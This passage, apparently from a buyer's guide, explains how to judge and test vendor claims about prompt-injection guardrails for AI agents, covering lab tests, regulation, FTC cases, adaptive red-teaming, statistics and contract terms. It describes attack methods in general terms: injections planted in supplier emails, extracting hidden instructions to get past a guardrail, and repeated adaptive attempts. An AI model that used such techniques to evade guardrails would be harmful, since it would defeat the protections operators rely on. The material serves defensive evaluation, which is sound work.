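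SecureIQLab funds the comparison and then sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy that right, so the lab would probably earn more if many products did well. This conflict of interest is weaker than a vendor's when it tests its own product, and it isn't evidence that the lab inflates scores.

The lab also does work for individual vendors. F5 says it "engaged" SecureIQLab to test its guardrail and took no part in designing or running the test. F5's guardrail is also listed for the comparison that SecureIQLab funds itself. The lab's marketing page, *Independent validation. The layer your stack is missing*, describes its tests as non-commissioned, but that evidently isn't true of all of them.

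F5 (2026) reports that its guardrail blocked 98.36% of the 19,679 attacks in that test, and 99.33% of the prompt injections. In a second SecureIQLab test, the guardrail and F5's web application firewall together blocked 95% of prompt injections, so the share that got through was about seven times higher. F5 doesn't give the number of injections in either test, so some of the difference could be chance.

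F5's announcements also leave out the guardrail's false positive rate. F5 gives a "false positive avoidance" score of 93.4% for its web application firewall, which suggests the firewall wrongly blocked 6.6% of legitimate requests. The guardrail's 98.36% is hard to interpret without a similar figure.

### What AMTSO compliance certifies

SecureIQLab designed its comparison to meet a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which sets rules for how laboratories test security products. In its test plan, the lab promises to announce the test publicly, treat products fairly and equally, and disclose its funding, any material conflicts of interest and any known imbalance in the design.

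These promises cover how the test is run. A guardrail could score 0% in a compliant test, so a vendor that advertises an "AMTSO-compliant" result hasn't shown that its product is secure. Compliance also doesn't show that the test used the right attacks. SecureIQLab signed the promises itself, "to the best of my knowledge and belief", and takes sole responsibility for the plan's content.

The public listing still helps buyers, because they can compare a finished report with what the lab promised beforehand. AMTSO's entry for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), has the identifier TP193. But the plan uses TP158, which SecureIQLab's marketing page assigns to its cloud firewall test, so a buyer who searches for that number may find the wrong test.

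SecureIQLab scheduled the results for 20 July 2026, and in June AMTSO's entry listed the same date. The lab planned to release a report on each product and one comparing them all. A vendor that says it took part should be able to provide both, and participation alone is no evidence that its guardrail works.

### NSS Labs' eight dimensions

NSS Labs has more of a record of testing conventional security products. In November 2025, it tested seven network firewalls, and their security scores ranged from 46% to almost 100%, according to NSS Labs (2026). Firewalls from Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks failed to stop attacks disguised with some techniques. Both companies fixed the problem, and 20 days after the first results, NSS Labs had raised their ratings from "Caution" to "Recommended".

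Independent testing was useful there because it separated good products from bad ones and led two vendors to fix theirs. Passing a similar retest would be weaker evidence that a guardrail is secure, because a firewall update can rule out a particular way of disguising network traffic, while an attacker can keep finding new ways to phrase an injection.

The lab's reports can also be usefully specific. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) gives a cloud security service an overall score of 98.85% and reports that the service blocked 4,807 of 4,873 malware samples and wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate items. Buyers should expect at least this much detail about a guardrail.

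In April 2026, the lab released its method for testing "AI Protection Systems", its name for guardrails. The eight dimensions are:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy in enforcing policies
- security of agents and their tool calls
- logging and auditing
- performance and scalability
- integration with different models

This programme covers tool calls, which makes it broader than SecureIQLab's for companies that use agents. Keysight Technologies, the lead partner, helps develop and run the tests.

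NSS Labs fits the testing to the features each vendor publicly documents and doesn't aim to name a winner. This avoids penalising a specialised product for features it never offered, but it makes overall scores hard to compare. A guardrail whose vendor doesn't claim that it checks tool calls could skip tests on which a competitor loses points. Buyers therefore need to know which dimensions the lab tested as well as the scores. NSS Labs' news page had listed no results from the programme by 30 June 2026.

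In March, NSS Labs published two white papers developed with help from Amazon Web Services (AWS), F5 and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails. The second contains questions, warning signs and numerical criteria for buyers. IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that the lab's recommendations cover attacks in inputs, data leaks through outputs, and safeguards for agents. Vendors know a lot about how guardrails fail in use, but they might prefer criteria on which their own products do well. F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) acknowledges that the industry lacks "broadly accepted, rigorous standards" for determining whether AI security controls work.

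### Can the laboratories' attackers adapt?

SecureIQLab's plan combines predefined, scripted attacks with manual red teaming, which the lab includes for "creativity and evasive techniques". The lab runs each case several times to check that the result is consistent, not to give an attacker more chances.

In some scenarios, the attacker does learn from the system. In one, the attacker questions it repeatedly to reconstruct the operator's hidden instructions, and in another, the attacker uses those instructions to get past the guardrail. But the plan doesn't specify how many attempts the human testers get, whether they know how the detector works, or whether they keep revising an attack after the product blocks it. The earlier tests with adaptive attackers showed that these details matter a lot.

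A SecureIQLab executive quoted by CIO Influence says the lab's platform uses AI to "generate, adapt, and sequence" test scenarios. That could mean changing the attacks in response to each product, or only keeping them up to date with new threats. Updating the attacks would make a better static test, but it wouldn't reproduce an attacker who studies the product.

NSS Labs plans to use hundreds of thousands of attack variations. It says it doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to tune their products to the test and so improves the test's evaluation validity. The test's security validity also depends on whether the attackers can respond to the product, and hiding test cases doesn't change that.

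A buyer could also ask either lab to report the share of attack goals that a tester achieves within 1, 10 and 100 attempts when the tester sees each response and can revise the attack.

### Certificates for something else

Vendors often display certificates that have little to do with prompt injection. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, and ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. Neither covers weaknesses specific to language models, according to Jannawar's *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*. A company could still include prompt injection among the risks it manages under ISO 27001, but the certificate wouldn't show how many attacks its guardrail stops. These documents are more useful for judging whether a vendor will protect the prompts customers send it.

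The term "AI firewall" can also be misleading. In September 2026, a Chinese state standards laboratory announced that a Huawei product had passed its first test of AI firewalls, according to 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026). That product is a network firewall that uses AI to recognise malicious traffic, so passing the test isn't evidence that it protects a language model from injected instructions.

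### What official texts ask for

The main official texts for a buyer in Europe or the United States are the EU's AI Act, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, a British code of practice, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, and a White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. None of them sets a minimum recall or a maximum attack success rate.

| Text | Force | Does it require a test? | Required performance |
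|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, for high-risk systems and the most powerful general models | An "appropriate" level for high-risk systems |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Yes, for companies that adopt it | No figure |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Voluntary | Yes, for companies that adopt it | No figure |
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Guidance | No | None |
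| White House memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | Yes, for "high-impact" uses | No general figure |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make the model fail. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but lets the provider choose ones that suit the system's purpose. A provider could therefore test with fixed attacks, adaptive attacks or both, and would have to justify its choice.

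The duties fall mainly on the provider of the high-risk system, not on the vendor of a guardrail inside it. A tool that scores job applicants' CVs would generally count as high-risk because the Act covers recruitment, but an agent that copies delivery dates into a calendar normally wouldn't. Most providers of systems for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, can assess their own compliance, so they generally don't have to hire an outside laboratory.

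Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. SecureIQLab nevertheless presented 2 August 2026 as the Act's deadline on its marketing page for a March 2026 conference, and told companies they needed independent validation. A buyer should check the current text of the law before accepting a deadline from a company that sells tests.

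Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. This testing covers the model, so it doesn't show how well a customer's application or separately purchased guardrail resists attacks.

The British government published its code in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for its standard. Under the code, developers are expected to test a system's security before releasing it, and operators to test it again before deploying it. The second test matters because the operator adds its own tools, data and permissions after the developer has finished. The code recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them.

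NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks, including indirect prompt injection, and describes the limits of known defences. It gives testers a common vocabulary but sets no requirements. In January 2026, NIST's AI centre asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents. Such requests can lead to standards, but they don't oblige anyone to do anything.

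The official texts don't mention adapting attacks, and tests by American government researchers show why that matters. In January 2025, the centre's predecessor described an AgentDojo test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, which red teamers developed for the test, succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate on a smaller set of tasks from 57% to 80%. A company that tried only the existing attacks, once each, could still truthfully say it had tested its agent for security.

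The White House memorandum issued in April 2025 requires US agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, with tests that reflect the results they expect in practice. "High-impact" covers uses such as decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people, so it can exclude a chat assistant that is easy to attack. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to seek contracts that let them keep monitoring and evaluating what they buy, and private companies can ask for the same terms.

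### When an accuracy claim is false

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims even where no law requires a particular level of accuracy. In 2025, it brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text. The FTC also said the tool had been developed for academic writing, although Workado marketed it for much wider use.

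The case closely resembles the problem of detectors that do well only on familiar data. A guardrail vendor could measure 98% accuracy on its own collection of prompts and then advertise that figure to a company that needs to scan contracts. The settlement allows Workado to make accuracy claims only if it has reliable evidence for them when it makes them.

Two earlier FTC cases, both from 2024, concern security products. The FTC accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. It accused IntelliVision of lacking adequate evidence for its claim that photos or videos couldn't trick its facial recognition software. IntelliVision's claim is the closest of the three to a promise that a guardrail will "stop" prompt injection, because both concern people who deliberately try to fool the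 product.

These cases suggest that a vendor should have evidence from tests against realistic attackers before making such a promise. They don't establish how strong those attackers have to be, because all three ended in settlements and none involved a guardrail for language models. A narrower claim, such as "98% on this fixed set of attacks", would be much harder to challenge if the figure was correct, but it could still lead a customer to expect protection that the product doesn't provide.

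## How can a buyer test a product before and after purchase?

Suppose the company whose agent reads suppliers' emails now wants the agent to answer them too. The agent will have to read contracts and send mail, so the company can't prevent leaks just by removing permissions, and it decides to buy a guardrail. A laboratory's report may help it choose candidates, but the company has to test a product with its own agent and mail to find out how it would work with them.

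### Threat model and pass marks

The company first writes down what kind of attacker it expects. This is an outsider who wants the company's contracts, can email any employee, knows which guardrail the company uses and can open an account to practise on. The attacker receives the agent's replies but can't see its reasoning, and will spend up to two weeks and $5,000. Only employees can give the agent instructions directly, so the company leaves jailbreaks out of the test.

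The two harms that matter most are the agent sending a confidential file to an outsider and the agent agreeing to something in an employee's name, such as a higher price. The guardrail could also do harm by blocking genuine mail. The company sets a pass mark for each test before it has any results, so nobody can lower the standard to suit a favourite product.

| Test | What the company runs | Pass mark |
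|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4,000 real supplier emails | At most 20 flagged (0.5%) |
| Recall | 300 new attacks planted in supplier emails | At least 240 flagged (80%) |
| Harm | The same 300 attacks and 200 ordinary tasks, with the guardrail on and off | Harmful actions at least halved, and at most four ordinary tasks lost |
| Adaptive attack | 20 goals, with up to 200 emails for each | At most two goals achieved |

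These numbers suit one imaginary company. An agent that can pay invoices would need stricter ones.

### False alarms on the company's own mail

The company runs the guardrail on 1,000 old emails to choose a threshold, then keeps that threshold for every later test. Otherwise the vendor could show a low false positive rate at one setting and high recall at another.

Next, the guardrail scores 4,000 more recent emails without blocking any. Someone reads every email it flags, because some may be real attacks. If 20 of the flags are false, the measured rate is 0.5%, and the true rate for similar mail is probably between 0.3% and 0.8%. At 1,000 supplier emails a week, that means three to eight false alarms. The sample should include long contracts and the other tool results the agent reads. The company should count interrupted tasks as well as flagged emails.

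Supplier mail contains personal data and trade secrets, so the company needs to know where the guardrail sends it. Check Point (2026) offers a self-hosted version of Lakera Guard that keeps personal data in the customer's own environment, unless support or other agreed services require otherwise. Self-hosting can also prevent the vendor from seeing the company's test attacks.

### Attacks the vendor hasn't seen

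People with no connection to the vendor devise 30 ways of injecting an instruction and plant each in ten real supplier emails, which gives 300 attacks. The company also runs the same emails without the injections, so a detector can't score well just by recognising the email format.

If the guardrail flags 240 of the 300 attacks, its recall is 80%. If the attacks were all independent, the margin of error would give a range of 75% to 84%. But the detector may treat all ten copies of a technique alike, in which case the company has effectively tested only 30 attacks and the range widens to 63–90%.

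A vendor that hosts the guardrail receives the buyer's test attacks and could train on them, so the buyer will need some new attacks for each retest.

### With the guardrail on and off

For the third test, the company builds a copy of the agent with a test mailbox and fake contracts. It runs the 300 attacks with the guardrail on and off, allowing the same number of attempts each time. A program checks whether a contract left the mailbox, and a person checks whether any reply made a promise to a supplier. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assessments, similarly measures a system's safety before and after adding a guardrail, along with any loss in service quality.

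Suppose 24 of the 300 attacks make the agent do something harmful without the guardrail, and six do with it. The guardrail flagged 240 attacks, but its value to the company is the 18 harmful actions it prevented, because the model would have ignored most of the attacks anyway.

A guardrail's effect is hard to measure on a model that already resists almost every attack. Three attacks might succeed without the guardrail and none with it. But if the guardrail had no effect and those three differences were due to chance, all three would still favour it one time in eight. The company would need stronger attacks to find out whether the guardrail helps.

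### What zero successes would show

If each attack has a probability *p* of success and the attacks are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Independent attacks | Upper bound after no successes | Upper bound after one success |
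|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Zero successes in 300 trials puts the attack success rate below about 1%, but only for attacks like those in the sample. If the 300 emails contain only 30 techniques, that upper bound could be as high as 9.5%. Even a true rate of 1% may be too high if an attacker can send 100 emails. The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the failed attempts and writes a new attack.

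### A test with a budget

The company therefore hires a tester to play the attacker in its threat model. The tester gets ten working days, $5,000 for accounts and computing, the name of the guardrail and a practice copy that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged". With the tester's fee of $1,500 a day, the test costs $20,000 in total.

The tools also have to fit the threat model. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank testing its security. Lockpicks help a red team test the building, but they may expose the team if its job is to fool the employees. Similarly, a tool that only sends chat messages can't test an agent that an outsider reaches by email.

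The tester reports how many of the 20 goals the attacks achieved within 1, 10, 100 and 200 emails, and how much the cheapest successful attack cost. The tester also develops some attacks on the practice copy and sends each to the test mailbox only once, as a careful attacker would to avoid raising alarms. The guardrail uses the same threshold throughout as in the false alarm test.

If the tester achieves none of the 20 goals, the statistical upper bound on the success rate is 14%. That bound assumes the goals are a random sample of those an attacker might have, and it applies only to this tester and this budget. The result is still better evidence of security than blocking all of 3,000 fixed attacks, because the tester could adapt the attacks to the product.

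### OWASP's criteria for choosing a tester

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, version 1.0, released in February 2026, is a guide to choosing consultancies and automated tools that attack AI systems. This company could use it to hire its tester, but not to choose its guardrail.

The guide classes chatbots, internal assistants and document search as "simple", according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. Providers should test these with multi-turn conversations, false personas, repeated attempts and attacks on the documents that the system retrieves. The "advanced" class covers agents that call tools, groups of agents, and systems that use MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. For these, providers should also test whether an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory, spread an attack from one agent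 to another, or get an ordinary user's agent to use an administrator's tools.

A good provider runs tests that others can repeat, finds problems specific to the customer, has people verify serious findings, and explains how each failure would affect the business. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests limited to what the model writes.

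usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) calls the split into two classes too broad, because a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. EchoLeak supports this, because Copilot would probably count as a simple system. usd also thinks the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites, apps and permissions around the model. The firm sells tests by human experts that cover exactly those things, but the criticism is still reasonable.

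The criteria, as Help Net Security describes them, would catch some of the ways in which a test can mislead.

| Problem with the test | Would the criteria catch it? |
|---|---|
| The provider ignores tool calls | Yes |
| Nobody can reproduce the severity scores | Yes |
| The judge counts failed attacks as successes | Mostly, because people verify serious findings |
| The judge misses successful attacks | No, because the human check covers only reported findings |
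| Two tests allow different numbers of attempts | Only if the buyer recounts the attempts from the logs |
| Thousands of attacks share a few techniques | Partly, because good providers should produce new findings |
| The guardrail blocks too much ordinary mail | No, because the suggested measures concern attacks and errors by the system |

The last gap is the most serious for someone buying a guardrail. One suggested measure is the "guardrail bypass rate", on which a guardrail that blocked every email would get a perfect score. The buyer should also ask for the number of attempts per goal, the number of distinct techniques, and a human check of some attacks that the judge marked as failures.

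### Services that test guardrails

Some companies sell tests of other companies' guardrails. Mindgard, a Boston red-teaming company, launched one called GuardBuster in May 2026. Mindgard's *GuardBuster* describes tests repeated over time in the customer's own environment, with its models, tools, permissions and data. The tests include adaptive attacks, disguised text and manipulation over several turns. Aaron Portnoy, the company's chief product officer, said the service would help customers "push back on vendors", according to CIO Influence's *Mindgard Launches GuardBuster to Measure How AI Guardrails Perform in Real-World Environments*.

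This is close to what the company in the example needs. But Mindgard benefits when guardrails look weak, while guardrail vendors have the opposite incentive. Mindgard's launch announcement also gives no success rates, attempt limits or prices. A buyer should put the same conditions in Mindgard's contract as in any other tester's.

Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) suggests five questions for guardrail buyers: what an accuracy figure measures, whether the test used adaptive attacks, whether it took place in the buyer's environment, whether anyone independent validated it, and how testing will continue after deployment. These are good questions, but none directly covers how often the product interrupts ordinary work. The article mentions false positives only in its introduction, and Mindgard has less reason to stress them because it sells attack testing.

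### Who may test, and who may publish

Before testing, the buyer should check whether the vendor allows it. The table shows six companies' standard terms, which a signed contract can change.

| Company | Test by the buyer | Test by an outsider the buyer hires | Publishing the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Allowed | Not allowed for benchmarks | Allowed if others can repeat the test |
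| AWS | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if others can repeat the test |
| Palo Alto Networks | No ban | No ban | Not allowed |
| NeuralTrust | No ban | Probably needs permission | Not allowed |
| Check Point | No ban | Probably needs permission | No specific rule |
| Mindgard | No benchmarking | No benchmarking | Not allowed |

Google Cloud (2025) and AWS (2026) also require customers who use these rights to let the provider test their products in return. Google's ban on outside testers could leave a company without security staff unable to run a good test. It isn't clear whether attacking a copy of an agent counts as a "benchmark", so the company should get written permission.

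Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) bars customers from publishing comparisons of its products, although the company's research team published a comparison of three cloud platforms' guardrails. NeuralTrust's *Terms of service* (2024) bars customers from publishing benchmarks, although the company has also published test results for competitors' products. Check Point's *Terms of Service* doesn't specifically ban publishing comparisons or benchmarks, but it doesn't let customers give anyone else access.

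Mindgard's *End User License Agreement* (2026) forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking" of its software and treats the software's findings as confidential. The licence doesn't mention GuardBuster, so customers should check whether it applies. If it does, they may need Mindgard's permission to show the findings to the guardrail's vendor, which would make it harder to challenge the vendor.

Other companies' rules can also restrict testing. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's acceptable use policy forbids customers to disrupt a service or gain unauthorised access by evading the instructions that operators give a model. Ordinary red-teaming might break that rule. The *Beta Services Agreement* of Guide Labs, an AI company that doesn't sell guardrails, bans all the attacks described in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Testing firms may make the customer responsible for checking that other suppliers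 permit the test, as Sophos' *Web API Test Service Description* (2026) does.

Software vendors have long banned the publication of test results. Wheeler's *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* traces these bans to a 1982 study in which David DeWitt found that Oracle's database performed poorly. Wheeler writes that many researchers don't start such tests because they know they won't be able to publish. SC Magazine's *Silenced transparency effort looks to squash vendor restrictions on product reviews* quotes a critic of the bans who argues that insurers can't set fair discounts for security tools without test results.

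Courts may not always enforce these clauses. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* describes a case in which a New York court ordered the security company Network Associates to count its sales under a restrictive clause so that the court could set a penalty. But TechTarget, reporting on a later dispute between Cisco and NSS Labs, found the law unclear. For most buyers, negotiating the right to publish results, or at least to share them with auditors and insurers, before signing is easier than going to court.

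### What to put in the contract

Standard terms give customers almost nothing when a guardrail misses an attack. Check Point aims to keep its "AI Application Security" service, which presumably includes its guardrail, available 99.5% of the time. If it falls short, the customer can claim between three and ten extra days of service, but missed attacks don't qualify for this credit. Check Point also limits its liability to the licence fee. Palo Alto Networks doesn't promise protection against all threats, and it generally limits its liability to $1 million or the price of the product, whichever is higher.

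A vendor can promise that its product will keep passing an agreed test, though it can't reasonably promise to stop every attack. Palo Alto Networks already guarantees that its subscriptions will broadly match their published specifications. A buyer could ask a vendor to include the pass marks for false alarms and recall in such a specification. The buyer could also ask for the right to cancel and get a refund if the product fails a retest and the vendor can't fix it within 30 days. The adaptive test is harder to use this way because its result depends partly on the tester's skill, so the two sides would have to agree on the tester and budget in advance.

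The vendor should also disclose the data behind its advertised figures, the threshold it used, the false positive rate, and any overlap between its training and test data. If it refuses to hand over the test attacks because other vendors could train on them, it could let an outside expert inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

NeuralTrust can change its service at any time, while an agreement from HiddenLayer requires both sides to approve product changes in writing, though that may refer to changes in an order rather than updates to a detector. Requiring written approval for every update would delay protection against new attacks. A compromise might be for the vendor to install urgent updates immediately and announce them the same day, but give two weeks' notice of other updates and let the customer keep the old version while testing the new one.

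Each log entry should contain the detector's decision, score, threshold and version, and the customer should be able to export the logs. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Lakera Guard*, the product's API can return its model version with a result, but this option is off by default. A customer who turns it on can see when the detector changed.

### Testing after the purchase

The company reruns its emails after every update and compares the decisions one by one. Recall could stay at 80% even if the guardrail now misses 15 attacks it used to catch and catches 15 it used to miss, and the company would want to know why. The company also adds new attack techniques each time, and repeats the adaptive test once a year or whenever the agent gets a new tool.

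Reading a random sample of unflagged mail would be less useful. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 300 will almost certainly contain none. The company could instead send the live system test attacks that ask for something harmless, such as a message to an address the company controls, and check whether anyone notices.

### Without a red team

A company with ten employees probably can't spend $20,000 on a tester. Its cheapest protection is to restrict what the agent can do, for example by letting it draft replies that an employee must read before sending.

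The company can also run the false alarm test, which takes little expertise. If a guardrail flags none of 600 old supplier emails, its false positive rate on similar mail is probably below 0.5%. Someone could then spend a day or two writing 30 attacks. A free tool such as Promptfoo can help, as can guides such as OWASP's *AI security testing* or the one from Japan's AI safety institute (AISI), which includes a list of tools. If all 30 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so the company shouldn't conclude that the product is safe. But if an amateur's attack works, the company has a good reason to reject the product or take away a permission.

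Small customers can rarely negotiate terms, but they can avoid long commitments. NeuralTrust lets customers cancel effective from the next billing or renewal period, so a customer who pays monthly can leave soon after a failed retest. Check Point generally gives no refund for the rest of the term.

### Common claims and the evidence for them

Vendors' claims often sound more general than the tests behind them. ITPro repeated a claim that Lakera's product responds in under 50 milliseconds, which could be true for a short prompt but false for a contract. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a ranking of guardrail models. The ranking compares models on GuardBench's data, not on supplier emails. The table lists the evidence a buyer could request for such claims and whether it would concern evaluation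 validity or security validity.

| Vendor's claim | Evidence that would support it | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Detects 98% of attacks" | Recall on new attacks in the buyer's kind of text, with the false positive rate at the same threshold | Evaluation validity |
| "Almost no false positives" | Flags and interrupted tasks on thousands of the buyer's own benign items | Evaluation validity |
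| "Responds in under 50 milliseconds" | Timings in the buyer's application, including its longest documents | Evaluation validity |
| "First on the leaderboard" | Recall at matched false positive rates on data that no vendor trained on or chose | Evaluation validity |
| "Tested with thousands of attacks" | The number of distinct techniques, and results on techniques left out of training | Evaluation validity |
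| "Cuts successful attacks by 90%" | Results with the product on and off, using the same goals, attempts and judge | Evaluation validity with fixed attacks; security validity if testers adapt to the product |
| "No attack succeeded in 300 trials" | A record of how the testers chose the attacks and whether they were independent | Evaluation validity |
| "Withstands determined attackers" | Goals achieved by a skilled tester with stated access, attempts, time and money | Security validity, for attackers within those limits |
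| "An injected email can't make the agent send files" | Proof that the mail service itself refuses, whatever the model asks for | Security validity |
| "No customer has had a breach" | Evidence that customers would have noticed one, and of how often attackers tried | Weak evidence of either |
| "Certified" or "compliant" | The certificate's scope and the full test report | Neither, unless the report includes relevant tests |
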